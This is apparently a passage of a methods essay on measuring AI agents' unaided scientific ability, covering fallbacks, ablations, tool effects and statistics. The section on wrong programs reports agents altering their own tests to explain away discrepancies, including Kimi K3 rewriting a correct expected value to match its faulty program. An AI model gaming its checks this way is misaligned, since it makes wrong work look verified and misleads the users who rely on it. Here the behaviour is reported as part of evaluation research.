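| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% | 42.9% | 78.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% | 38.8% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% | 14.1% | 80.0% | 53.5% |

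The two estimates differ because a model solves some tasks on some attempts but not on others. For Kimi K3 in one pass, the difference is 39 percentage points. A single attempt at each of those tasks would have produced many failures, even though the model could write the correct program.

The estimate for at least one success is also biased, because it rewards guessing. Suppose a task depends on choosing the right one of four sign conventions. A model that guesses at random has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, but less than a 2% chance of being right three times in a row. An evaluator should report both figures, or just the number of successes.

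Five failures in a row are limited evidence that a model doesn't know a result. They are unlikely to be occasional slips, because a model that succeeds 70% of the time would almost never fail five times in a row. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all five attempts 59% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, no successes in five attempts is compatible with any true success rate up to about 45%.

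Repeated attempts also show whether failures cluster in particular worlds. If Claude Opus 4.7 had had the same 26.4% chance of passing each DiscoverPhysics world, it should have passed about 78% of them at least once in five attempts, but it passed only 50%. Its chance of success must have been much higher in some worlds than in others, and bad luck is a poor explanation for the half it never passed.

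### Wrong programs that passed their own tests

Repeated attempts don't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 agent runs that ended with a wrong program. Three language models labelled the weaknesses in each agent's checks, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed. In 73.1% of the runs, the agent's tests left out relevant conditions. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that a wrong program can also have, and many runs had both faults.

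Less common faults are better evidence about knowledge. In 28.5% of the runs, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. In a task about metal hardening, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. The model may have understood the physics but mistaken a convention. An evaluator could check this by restating the parameter's definition and rerunning the task.

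In 12% of the runs, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to explain away a discrepancy. In another hardening task, Kimi K3 replaced the correct stress in one of its tests with a calculation that agreed with its faulty program. In 6% of the runs, the agent edited its program after the last test and submitted it unchecked.

These percentages don't measure how many failures came from ignorance, because the labels describe how the agent tested its program, not why the program was wrong. Hamdi and colleagues also left successful runs out of this analysis, and those runs may have had equally weak tests.

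### Supplying the missing science

If a model fails because it lacks some scientific knowledge, providing that knowledge should help. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real scientific software. In the benchmark, agents repair faults in programs from 20 fields. For 91 of the 119 tasks, the researchers could separate the scientific guidance from everything else. This guidance included principles, equations, expected properties and suggestions for the repair. Two models attempted the tasks with and without it.

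| Tasks solved, out of 91 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 33 (36.3%) | 15 (16.5%) |
| With guidance | 29 (31.9%) | 21 (23.1%) |
| Only without guidance | 12 | 3 |
| Only with guidance | 8 | 9 |

The guidance seemed to help the weaker model and hurt the stronger one, but neither difference is reliable. A sign test comparing the last two rows gives p-values of about 0.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.15 for DeepSeek. Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

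GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58 tasks without guidance and solved only 8 of them with it. DeepSeek failed 76 and solved 9 of them with guidance. Guidance helped each model solve no more than about one in seven of the tasks it had failed, so most failures probably had some cause other than lacking the information in the guidance. Xu and colleagues also found cases where the guidance misled GPT-5.6 Sol, which settled on the supplied explanation too early.

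Their manual review of the main experiment supports the same conclusion. Across eight agents and 639 classified failures, they attributed 177 (28%) to a missing or mistaken scientific concept. The largest group, 211 failures, consisted of repairs that were plausible in one place but incomplete or incompatible with the rest of the program. In another 153, the repair handled the visible case but didn't extend the same principle to new ones, which is arguably a gap in knowledge too. Even if all 153 are counted as knowledge gaps, almost half of the failures were of other kinds.

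### When a repair loop supplies the answer

An evaluator can reduce false negatives by letting the model correct its mistakes, but the feedback may include some of the knowledge being tested. In the Runge–Kutta test, the feedback could range from noting a missing bracket to giving the correct weights.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | What a later pass shows |
|---|---|
| A syntax error or a wrong field name | The model supplied the whole method |
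| Output from tests the model wrote | The model supplied the method and found its own mistake |
| "Incorrect", from the evaluator's hidden test | The model reached the answer, perhaps by elimination |
| The expected numbers | The program reproduces those numbers |
| A diagnosis or a suggested correction | The model can carry out advice |

Format-only repair stops at the first row. It would have helped the unguided agents in Ho and Li's quantum-computing test, which lost submissions to formatting errors. A good rule is to send only messages that somebody who didn't know the answer could have written. A Python error about an undefined variable meets this standard, as does a reminder to return metres if the instructions already asked for metres, but "You need a fourth slope" does not.

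SimpleAgent goes as far as the second row. It mixes syntax repair with numerical testing, so its results don't show how much format-only repair would have achieved.

Simply telling the model that it was wrong can give the answer away if the model has enough submissions to try every plausible answer.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried a loop that reaches the last row. One model wrote the program, and a second tested a compiled copy and sent back written comments, which could include suspected causes and corrections. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the program and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, the chance of succeeding all three times was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable in one pass.

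In one run with the roles reversed, Astra's comments led Fable to correct part of a calculation for a stretched rubber-like material. Astra then noticed that shifting the whole boundary sideways moved an interior point by the wrong amount. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it. The finished program is evidence of what the two models know together, because Fable might never have looked for the error without Astra's test.

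*AInstein* contains a more extreme case, from a separate set of research-planning problems. Scores rose by 2–4% when Mishra and colleagues let a reviewer invent its own criteria for criticising a plan, and by 23–26% when they gave the model and the reviewer the actual marking scheme. A manual check found that the invented criteria covered about 70% of the real ones. Most of the rest were specific requirements, such as a named technique, that nobody could reliably infer from the problem but that feedback based on the marking scheme supplied.

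### Partial credit

Partial credit can show that a failed program was mostly right, or that the model understood a method it couldn't implement. PRBench's best agent, for example, scored far higher for understanding methods than for accurate data. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar gap in older models, which had to implement algorithms from language-processing papers. The models marked each step of their code with a comment, and GPT-4o matched these steps to those of a reference solution. Without search tools or access to the surrounding software, the models averaged 0.731 out of 1 on this measure, but most produced working code for fewer than 10% of the tasks.

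The credit the models earned is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because the prompt contained the paper's description of the algorithm and a model could get credit by restating it. The low success rate doesn't show that the models lacked knowledge, because they couldn't see the existing functions their code had to work with. When GPT-4o could search the software and test its code, its success rate rose from 4% to 26%.

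Partial credit can also include work the model didn't do. On *SWE-bench Science*, GPT-5.6 Sol's repairs passed an average of 75.6% of the hidden tests, though only 40.3% of the repairs passed all of them. Some of those tests were already passing before the agent changed anything. Xu and colleagues also report that the repairs fixed 70.0% of the previously failing tests, which is a better measure of the model's contribution. In the Runge–Kutta test, an evaluator could mark the slopes, the weights and the loop separately. A model that gets the slopes and weights right but makes an error in the loop knows the method.

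### Outcomes and inferences

| Outcome without fallbacks | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Passes repeatedly on a well-known result | The model can state or rebuild the result | Whether it could derive the result |
| Passes, with distinctive details of the original code | The model remembers that code | Whether it could manage without it |
| Passes in a world with altered laws | The model can go beyond the standard answer | Whether it chose from other known formulas |
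| Passes once in several attempts | The model can sometimes produce the result | Whether it guessed |
| Fails, then passes after a format correction | The model knew the method | How often it makes such slips |
| Fails, then passes after scientific advice | The model can use the advice | Whether it would have found the answer alone |
| Fails every attempt, with format errors corrected | The model rarely or never produces the result under these conditions | Whether it lacks the knowledge or can't turn it into a working program |

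## Measuring unaided success against task completion

To calculate a success rate, an evaluator has to decide whether a task completed by a fallback counts as a success. Barring fallbacks makes the rate more informative about the model but usually lowers it, because tasks that a fallback would have completed become failures. The completion rate with fallbacks is C = p + t × f, where p is the unaided success rate and t × f is the share of tasks completed by a fallback. If the model behaves the same either way, barring fallbacks lowers the rate by t × f.

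In real agents, the loss is harder to measure, partly because a model may behave differently without the fallback. An evaluator can use four designs, which measure slightly different things: running the same tasks with fallbacks on and off, running the fallback with no model, recomputing the agent's gain without the outputs the fallback supplied, or building the agent up one layer at a time.

### Fallbacks on and off

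The most direct design runs every task twice.

1. Fix the tasks, the model version, the number of attempts and the checks.
2. Run every task with fallbacks on, and log which part of the agent supplied each output.
3. Run every task again with fallbacks off. The model gets the same attempts and the same error messages, and its failures count as failures.
4. Compare the two results task by task.

Here is an invented data set of 50 tasks:

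| | Accepted with fallbacks off | Not accepted with fallbacks off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted with fallbacks on | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Not accepted with fallbacks on | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 50 |

The completion rate is 38/50, or 76%, and the unaided success rate is 26/50, or 52%. Fallbacks therefore add 24 points. Only the 16 tasks whose outcome changed contribute to this difference. If b tasks pass only with fallbacks on, c pass only with them off, and there are n tasks, then:

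- difference = (b − c)/n = (14 − 2)/50 = 0.24
- standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(16 − 2.88)/50 = 0.072
- 95% interval = 0.24 ± 1.96 × 0.072, or about 10 to 38 points

Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from 6 to 42 points, because it ignores that easy tasks tend to pass both times and hard ones tend to fail both times. The formula is only approximate when few outcomes change. A sign test on the 16 tasks whose outcomes changed gives p = 0.004, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

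Two tasks passed only with fallbacks off. Ordinary variation between runs could explain this, or the fallback could have replaced a right answer.

If each task has several runs, the evaluator should average the runs within each task before using the formula, or resample whole tasks. Ten runs of one task are much less informative than one run of each of ten tasks.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tests whether a prewritten plan helps agents with simulated customer-service tasks in a shop. It compares 265 pairs of runs, matched by model, task and repetition, across four models and 23 tasks. The same method can be used to compare runs with and without a fallback. Agents with the plan had a success rate 7.17 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36 points, calculated by resampling whole tasks 5,000 times. The result depends on which models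 are included, since leaving out either DeepSeek Flash or Qwen widens the interval to include zero.

The agents without the plan received a shuffled copy of the shop's policy, cut or repeated to match the plan's word count. This controls for prompt length, since removing an aid usually shortens the prompt, which could itself change the result. Agents scored 1.89 points higher with the shuffled text than with no added text, so it did no visible harm. An evaluator who removes a formula library from a prompt could use the same kind of control.

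In 25 of the pairs, at least one conversation ended before the agent received its text. Zhang and colleagues kept these pairs in the main analysis, and excluding them changed the difference only slightly, to 7.50 points. Keeping all tasks is also the right default when studying fallbacks, because an analysis limited to tasks where a fallback fired includes only tasks the model failed.

*LDP* compares simulated completion rates for two protocols, 100% for LDP, which has fallbacks, and 35% for A2A, which doesn't. The protocols also differ in other ways, so this isn't a comparison of the same system with and without fallbacks. LDP's fallbacks only simplify the message format. Both rates come from applying fixed rules to 40 failures, so they describe how the protocols are specified. The 35% is also hard to reconstruct, because A2A completed 33% of tasks after one kind of failure, 50% after another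 and none after the remaining two, which would average 21% if the four kinds were equally common.

### The fallback with no model

A high completion rate is less impressive if the agent would have achieved it without a model.

1. Replace every response from the model with a failure, so that the fallback fires each time.
2. Run all the tasks with the usual checks.
3. Record the share of tasks accepted. This is the fallback-only score.
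4. Record the same share for the tasks that triggered the fallback in the ordinary run.

The last two figures can differ a lot because a fallback may do well on easy tasks, which the model also solves, and badly on the tasks where it is needed. Only the figure for triggered tasks estimates f.

*REASONING COMPILER* comes close to this design. A language model suggests changes that could make a program run faster, such as splitting a loop into blocks, and a search procedure tries them. If none of the model's suggestions in a search step is valid, the search chooses a change without the model. Running the same search without the model shows roughly what would happen if the fallback were used at every step. The table gives the speedup for one component of the language model Llama-3-8B after the search had tried 36 and 600 changes.

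| Model making the suggestions | Trigger rate | Speedup after 36 | Speedup after 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.68× | 9.94× |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 7.08× | 11.33× |
| o1-mini | 0% | 4.64× | 11.77× |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.08% | 9.68× | 9.81× |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen (32B) | 0.17% | 8.14× | 9.98× |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10.50% | 5.87× | 10.52× |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen (7B) | 17.20% | 4.86× | 11.58× |

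After 600 changes, the search with no model did about as well as the search with either of the two larger open models. The model with the highest trigger rate had the second-best result. Most of the final speedup on this program therefore seems to come from the search, and a good model mainly helps the search get there sooner. But a fallback-only score for one task is weak evidence about another. On a component of Llama-4-Scout, the search with GPT-4o mini reached a 12.74-fold speedup after 20 changes, while the search alone reached only 8.90-fold after 3,000.

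The trigger rates are shares of search steps, not of tasks. At 17.2% per step, almost any run with hundreds of steps will use the fallback at least once. The rates are also a poor measure of what the models know about making programs faster, because the fallback fires only when a model misnames a change or suggests one that can't be used at that point. A valid suggestion that makes the program slower doesn't trigger it.

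### Recomputing the gain

An evaluator who has logged the origin of every output can estimate the fallback's contribution without a second run.

1. Compute the agent's score and its gain over a baseline.
2. Mark every task on which the fallback supplied the final output.
3. Count those tasks as failures and recompute the score.
4. Recompute the gain. The drop is the fallback's contribution.

Dropping the marked tasks from the calculation gives a misleadingly high score, because the fallback fires where the model failed and the remaining tasks are easier than the full set. In the invented data, suppose the fallback fired on 20 of the 50 tasks and the scaffold accepted 13 of its outputs. The model then supplied the other 25 accepted outputs. Counting the fallback's outputs as failures gives 25/50, or 50%, close to the 52% from the separate run. Dropping the 20 tasks gives 25/30, or 83%, which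 is higher than the agent's score with fallbacks on.

Recomputing the success rate from existing logs takes less compute than a second run, but it can't show how the model would behave without the fallback. If the model failed the third step of a ten-step task and a stored formula supplied the result, the model's work on the remaining seven steps built on that result. If the log records only the source of the final output, the whole task will count as the model's unaided work.

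*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete set of published fallback figures. In the SEVerA system, one language model writes a program that calls a language model to do a task. Each call has a contract, a formal condition that the output must satisfy. At run time, the called model gets up to five attempts. A checker rejects any output that breaks the contract and reports which part it broke. If all five attempts fail, a fallback supplies an output that a verifier has already proved will satisfy the contract.

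An agent can satisfy the contract without solving the task. Two of the benchmarks, HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove a program correct. The agent has to add annotations that the verifier needs, but the contract only forbids it to change the program itself. In the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, the agent serves simulated customers, and each action has to follow company policy. In GSM-Symbolic, the agent turns word problems into mathematical expressions, which have to be well formed.

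The table's first five columns are in percentages, and the gains are in percentage points over the best baseline. "Model alone" is the same language model without SEVerA.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Best baseline | SEVerA | Trigger rate | Fallback only | Gain | Gain without fallback instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 | 86.9 | 97.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 | 81.6 | 89.1 | 7.9 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
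| τ²-bench retail | 11.3 | 42.2 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 13.2 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 21.6 | 5.4 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 | 44.7 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

The fallback alone scores 29.3% on DafnyBench. It returns the program unchanged, which always satisfies the contract. Some DafnyBench programs already pass the verifier without added annotations, so returning them unchanged counts as solving them. The 29.3% therefore reflects which programs are in the benchmark, and an agent that did nothing would get the same score.

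If SEVerA and the baseline both pass every program that needs no work, then SEVerA solves about 85% of the remaining programs and the baseline about 74%. SEVerA's lead, which is 7.5 points across all programs, would be almost 11 points on those that need work.

SEVerA's fallback fired on only 7.9% of the DafnyBench tasks, and excluding those tasks lowered the gain by 1.6 points. The 29.3% is not the share of SEVerA's successes that the fallback supplied. The largest drop on any benchmark was 3.5 points, for the airline tasks. These figures support Banerjee and colleagues' view that most of the gain doesn't come from the fallback.

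An agent can succeed without triggering its fallback and still depend on other parts of its scaffold. On the retail tasks, the model alone succeeded 11.3% of the time and SEVerA 53.6%, but the fallback accounted for less than one percentage point of the gain. Almost all of the rest came from other parts of the scaffold, such as the generated program, the policy checks and the repeated attempts. On HumanEvalDafny, when the model had to retry without the checker's error messages, the fallback trigger rate rose from 5.1% to 9.1% and the success rate fell from 97.0% to 88.8%.

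Banerjee and colleagues also retrained the model for GSM-Symbolic, which raised its gain over the baseline from 8.5 points to 21.3. Removing the problems where the fallback ran can't reveal this effect, because it ran on only one of the 47 test problems.

The airline result also rests on only 38 tasks, excluding those used for training or as examples. SEVerA solved 20 and the baseline solved 15. Treating these as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of roughly −9 to +35 percentage points. A paired interval would probably be narrower, but calculating it requires the results for each task.

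It is unclear whether "excluding" the fallback instances meant counting them as failures or dropping them. On GSM-Symbolic, the unchanged gain of 21.3 points is exactly 10 of 47 problems, which fits counting the one fallback instance as a failure. But the airline figure of 9.7 points isn't a whole number of tasks out of 38. None of the five benchmarks tests scientific knowledge. Banerjee and colleagues also had SEVerA recover formulas from noisy data, which is closer to a scientific test, but their fallback figures don't cover it.

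### Adding layers one at a time

The designs above start from a complete agent. An evaluator can also build the agent up and see when its score rises.

1. Build a version that can do the task without a model.
2. Add one layer and rerun the same tasks.
3. Record the change in the score and how often the agent called the model.
4. Repeat until the agent is complete, then run a model without the layers for comparison.

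Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, did this with a version of Battleship. The player has 40 shots to find 14 ship squares on an 8 × 8 board and may ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are. The information returned is sometimes wrong. Each version of the agent played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

The simplest version estimates where the ships are and fires at the square most likely to contain one. The planning layer compares possible shots and questions by how much each would narrow down the ships' positions. The reflection layer uses fixed rules to change the strategy when the agent's predictions have been poor for several turns. Only the last layer uses a language model, a small version of Gemma 4, which can propose the change of strategy in place of the fixed rules.

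| Player | Turns with a model call | Games won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 0% | 50.0% | 37.1–62.9% |
| With planning | 0% | 74.1% | 61.1–83.9% |
| With reflection installed but off | 0% | 57.4% | 44.2–69.7% |
| With reflection on | 0% | 55.6% | 42.4–68.0% |
| With model-backed revision | 4.3% | 53.7% | 40.6–66.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0–6.6% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% | 19.1–42.8% |
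| GPT-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% | 65.1–86.8% |

The planning layer raised wins by 24.1 points without calling the model. An agent with this layer could therefore do well on a test of the model's knowledge of Battleship regardless of what the model knew.

Jung and Son call the intervals for the first two versions non-overlapping, but they overlap slightly, between 61.1% and 62.9%. This doesn't undermine the result, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is clearly above zero. In the invented data set, for example, the intervals for the two rates (39–65% and 63–86%) overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. For the planning layer, a simple calculation that treats the 54 games as independent gives an interval of about 6 to 42 points for the difference. Three games on the same board aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is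 probably somewhat larger.

The reflection layer's effect is harder to determine. Wins fell by 16.7 points when Jung and Son added the layer, even with reflection switched off. They acknowledge that the new version also had different rules for when to ask questions. It asked 8.0 questions per game instead of 11.9, which may explain the drop. To isolate the effect of reflection, they would have had to keep the question rules the same. Turning reflection on changed wins by only 1.8 points on average, because it helped much on some boards and hurt much on others.

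The model-backed layer seems to have contributed little, but the experiment is a weak test of what a model could contribute. The agent consulted the model only when its own confidence was low, on 4.3% of turns. The model's proposals may have affected even fewer turns, because a fixed rule changes the strategy instead if the model's reply doesn't follow the required format. The experiment also never used GPT-5-mini, which won 77.8% of its games alone, in this layer.

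The sample is also too small to measure such a small effect reliably. In a first run of 18 games, the model-backed version won 61.1% and the version without model calls won 50.0%. With 54 games, the model-backed version won 53.7% and the version without model calls won 57.4%.

Jung and Son describe the model's role as "residual", meaning that it handles what the other layers leave. That is accurate for this agent, but how much is left for the model depends on the order in which the designers added the layers. If they had started with GPT-5-mini and added planning last, planning could have gained at most 22.2 points, because only that share of games remained to be won.

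### Why component effects need not add up

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks alone, 60% with either a template library or stored answers, and 65% with both. The two aids mostly help with the same tasks.

| Order or method | Credit to templates | Credit to stored answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add templates first | 20 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| Add stored answers first | 5 points | 20 points | 25 points |
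| Remove each from the full agent | 5 points | 5 points | 10 points |

An evaluator who removed one aid at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they add 25 points. This is a serious risk in a no-fallback test because agents often have several fallbacks for the same failure, and removing one may only trigger the next.

The losses from removing individual components can also add up to more than the whole gain when components depend on each other. In *HARNESS²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model revises an agent's scaffold during each task. The system raised the score on a set of office and programming tasks by 5.1 points, from 72.4 to 77.5. Removing its library of past lessons lowered the score by 3.1 points, removing the division of labour between two editors lowered it by 2.9, and removing the step that combines their changes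 lowered it by 1.6, for a total of 7.6. On a second benchmark, the losses add up to 7.4 points, while the whole gain was 4.5. Scores varied by a few points between runs, so some of the mismatch may be noise, but the losses exceed the gain on both benchmarks. We would expect this if, for example, the combining step is more useful when the editors propose different kinds of change.

Testing every combination of components is the surest way to find such interactions. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) did this for five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining several facts, a small Llama model averaged 0.233 out of 1 over ten repetitions with tool use alone, and scored 0.177 with all five components. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 in one set of runs but raised a larger Llama model's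 score by the same amount.

Liu also found that adding up a fixed effect for each component explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 combinations, and concluded that engineers can assess components separately. That conclusion seems too optimistic. Combinations with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043, so this one large effect probably accounts for most of the good fit. The formula could still be wrong about whether reflection helps a particular agent.

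Another of Liu's methods, the Shapley value, does make the credits add up. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. In the example with templates and stored answers, each aid gets 12.5 points. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing one aid from the full agent, which is a drop of 5 points.

Testing every combination of components requires 32 versions of the agent for five components and 1,024 for ten. For a no-fallback test, four versions are usually enough: the full agent, the agent with all fallbacks off, the fallbacks alone, and the model with only the permitted aids. An evaluator needs more versions only to identify which fallback was responsible for a success.

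Even a carefully measured effect may not carry over to another model or task. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), adding specialised subagents to a simple coding agent raised its score by 5.91 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 4.46 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Asclepius* (2026) tested three components of a clinical agent. Across all ten batches of cases, a self-revising scaffold was the most useful and subagents were the least, but on the held-out batches subagents were the most useful. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* gives a reason for one such difference between tasks. With the fluid simulator OpenFOAM, agents tended to leave out required files, so a check that stopped them from finishing early helped most. With LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, the files were usually complete but the values were wrong, so reference material helped more.

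The effect an ablation shows also depends on which outcome is measured. In the shop experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a final check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 right ones. The check ran after the agent had finished, so it couldn't change how many tasks the agent solved, but it lowered the completion rate and made the remaining completions more trustworthy. An ablation that measured only correct results would have shown no effect from the check.

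### What to report

Five entries let a reader separate the agent's performance from the model's. Here they are for the invented data set, with a fallback-only run added:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Completion rate | 38 of 50 tasks (76%) |
| Unaided success rate | 26 of 50 tasks (52%; 95% interval 39–65%) |
| Trigger rate | 20 of 50 tasks (40%), with 13 of the 20 outputs accepted |
| Fallback-only score | 35 of 50 tasks (70%) |
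| Permitted aids | Python and NumPy; three attempts; error messages about format only; no SciPy, templates or network |

The agent's fallback-only score is nearly as high as its completion rate, so it would do nearly as well without its model. Its unaided success rate, which measures the model alone, is considerably lower than the fallback-only score. Judged by its completion rate alone, the agent would look capable.

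The report should state what unit the trigger rate is measured in. *REASONING COMPILER* counts search steps and Banerjee and colleagues count final outputs, so their rates aren't comparable. The report should also state whether tasks that triggered a fallback count as failures or are excluded. In this example, the unaided success rate is 50% if they count as failures and 83% if they are excluded.

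"Unaided" has no fixed meaning without a list of the permitted aids, which is easy to leave out because it isn't a number. On HumanEvalDafny, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 73.7% of the tasks alone. SEVerA, which uses the same model, solved about 95%, even counting every fallback output as a failure. Either figure could appear in a table as the model's success rate with no fallbacks.

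## Which score suits which decision

Whether the completion rate or the unaided success rate matters more depends on what someone wants to decide with it.

### The case for keeping the tools

A laboratory that chose a research assistant by a no-fallback test could reject a good agent for lacking a skill it would rarely need. Scientists who need to solve a differential equation almost always call a library routine instead of writing a solver, because many other people have already used the routine and found its bugs. A deployed agent will have the same library, so it will rarely have to write a solver itself.

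Choosing the right routine also takes expertise in differential equations, which the Runge–Kutta test doesn't measure. For example, the exact solution of y′ = −1000y with y(0) = 1 drops to 0.00005 by t = 0.01, but a correct Runge–Kutta program that takes one step of that size gets 291, and each further step multiplies the value by 291 again. Mathematicians call such equations stiff. They require either tiny steps or an implicit method, which finds the new value by solving an equation that contains it. By default, SciPy's solve_ivp takes tiny steps on stiff equations, which would be far too slow for a problem like the burning methane that Yang's judge examined. It uses an implicit method if the caller adds method="Radau". A model could recite the four Runge–Kutta slopes without knowing when to add this argument.

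Defenders of no-fallback tests can reply that a score obtained with tools doesn't show whether the agent would notice if a tool gave a wrong result, or could work where no tool exists. Research often involves methods that are too new to have a software library.

### When tools lower the score

Tools don't always help, although the case for them assumes that they do. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school-level maths problems, most with distracting sentences added. They compared an agent that had a calculator with the same model reasoning step by step in plain text, and found that the tool didn't help on this simple task. They also tested two intermediate versions to see where the difference arose.

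| Problems solved | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Agent's prompt format, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The agents scored 14 to 33 points lower with a working calculator than with plain reasoning. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a "tool-use tax", the harm done by the procedure of calling tools. They calculate that the procedure lowered scores by 28 to 54 points and the calculator's output raised them by only 21 to 28. I trust the overall loss more than this division of it, because the division relies on a calculator that returns nothing, which may confuse a model more than having no calculator would.

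The distracting sentences don't explain the loss either, because the gap was 16 to 40 points on the original problems without them. Even when the calculator returned the right answer to the whole problem, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, below its score for plain reasoning.

The calculator added little to what the models could already do. Plain reasoning also solved 90 to 95% of the problems that an agent solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, agents with search tools scored only 0.6 to 2.5 points below plain reasoning. A tool is more valuable when it does something the model can't do well, as CP-SAT did when Wang and colleagues' models called it through Python. So the tool-use tax is a weak reason not to give an agent a scientific library, but it means an evaluator can't assume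 that an agent scores higher with tools.

### When a tool returns something wrong

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading tool results affect an agent. They kept the prompt and the loop the same and varied only whether the tools returned correct, missing or wrong results. For HotpotQA, a wrong search result was a paragraph from a different page than the one requested. For arithmetic, a wrong calculator result was off by about 10%, such as 66 for 12 × 5.

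| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Wrong results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The HotpotQA scores are F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are accuracy. In every row, the agent scored lower with wrong results than with no results.

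The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from the other three. Let T, N and W be the scores with correct, no and wrong results. If wrong results affect a share q of tasks, the agent averages (1 − q) × T + q × W. This equals N when

q = (T − N) / (T − W)

GPT-4o would do better on HotpotQA without search results if every search returned wrong evidence for more than about a fifth of the questions. Well-maintained scientific libraries are surely wrong much less often than that, so these figures favour keeping the tools. Occasional errors also do less damage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA when only its first search returned wrong evidence, not far below the 44.8 it scored with correct results.

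The true break-even shares may be lower, however, because the "No results" column may understate what the models could do without tools. An agent that gets no results from its tools still makes calls and waits for answers, and the useless calculator in the other experiment cut scores far below those for plain reasoning.

Believing the wrong evidence probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's drop to 2.8. With wrong evidence, it used 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps on average, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps. Either way, it could have answered about half of the questions from memory, but it almost never did when the tool returned wrong evidence.

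This weakens the reply to the case for tools, because a no-fallback test doesn't show whether an agent would notice a wrong result either, only roughly how well it could do after noticing. Zhang, Wan and colleagues added a check that repeated each query and rejected inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, the check caught nearly all the wrong results, but the final answers improved only modestly because the agent then had to rely on what the model knew. With Llama-3.1-8B, the check did harm. An evaluator has to plant faults to find out whether an agent notices them.

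### How much the scaffold matters

Two related studies of science agents suggest that the scaffold hardly matters. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* introduced Corral, a system for testing such agents, and applied it to four areas of chemistry and materials science. The choice between two common scaffolds made little difference to success, which depended much more on how well the tools fitted the task, judged by how similar their descriptions were in meaning. When a model already knew the field, a scaffold could add overhead without real benefit, as happened with the calculator.

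In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) also used Corral, with more than 25,000 runs across eight fields. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds, on tasks ranging from setting up molecular simulations to identifying the ions in an unknown solution. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each field from separate quiz questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict how often an agent would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the field and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

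Ríos-García and colleagues read the 1.5% too broadly when they conclude that the language model determines what an agent can do and that the scaffold has only a marginal effect. The figure describes the difference between two simple scaffolds. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, and in the other it sent the requests in a structured form. Both gave the model the same tools, which the analysis treats as part of the task environment. The figure therefore doesn't measure what an agent would lose if an evaluator took away a library or a formula collection.

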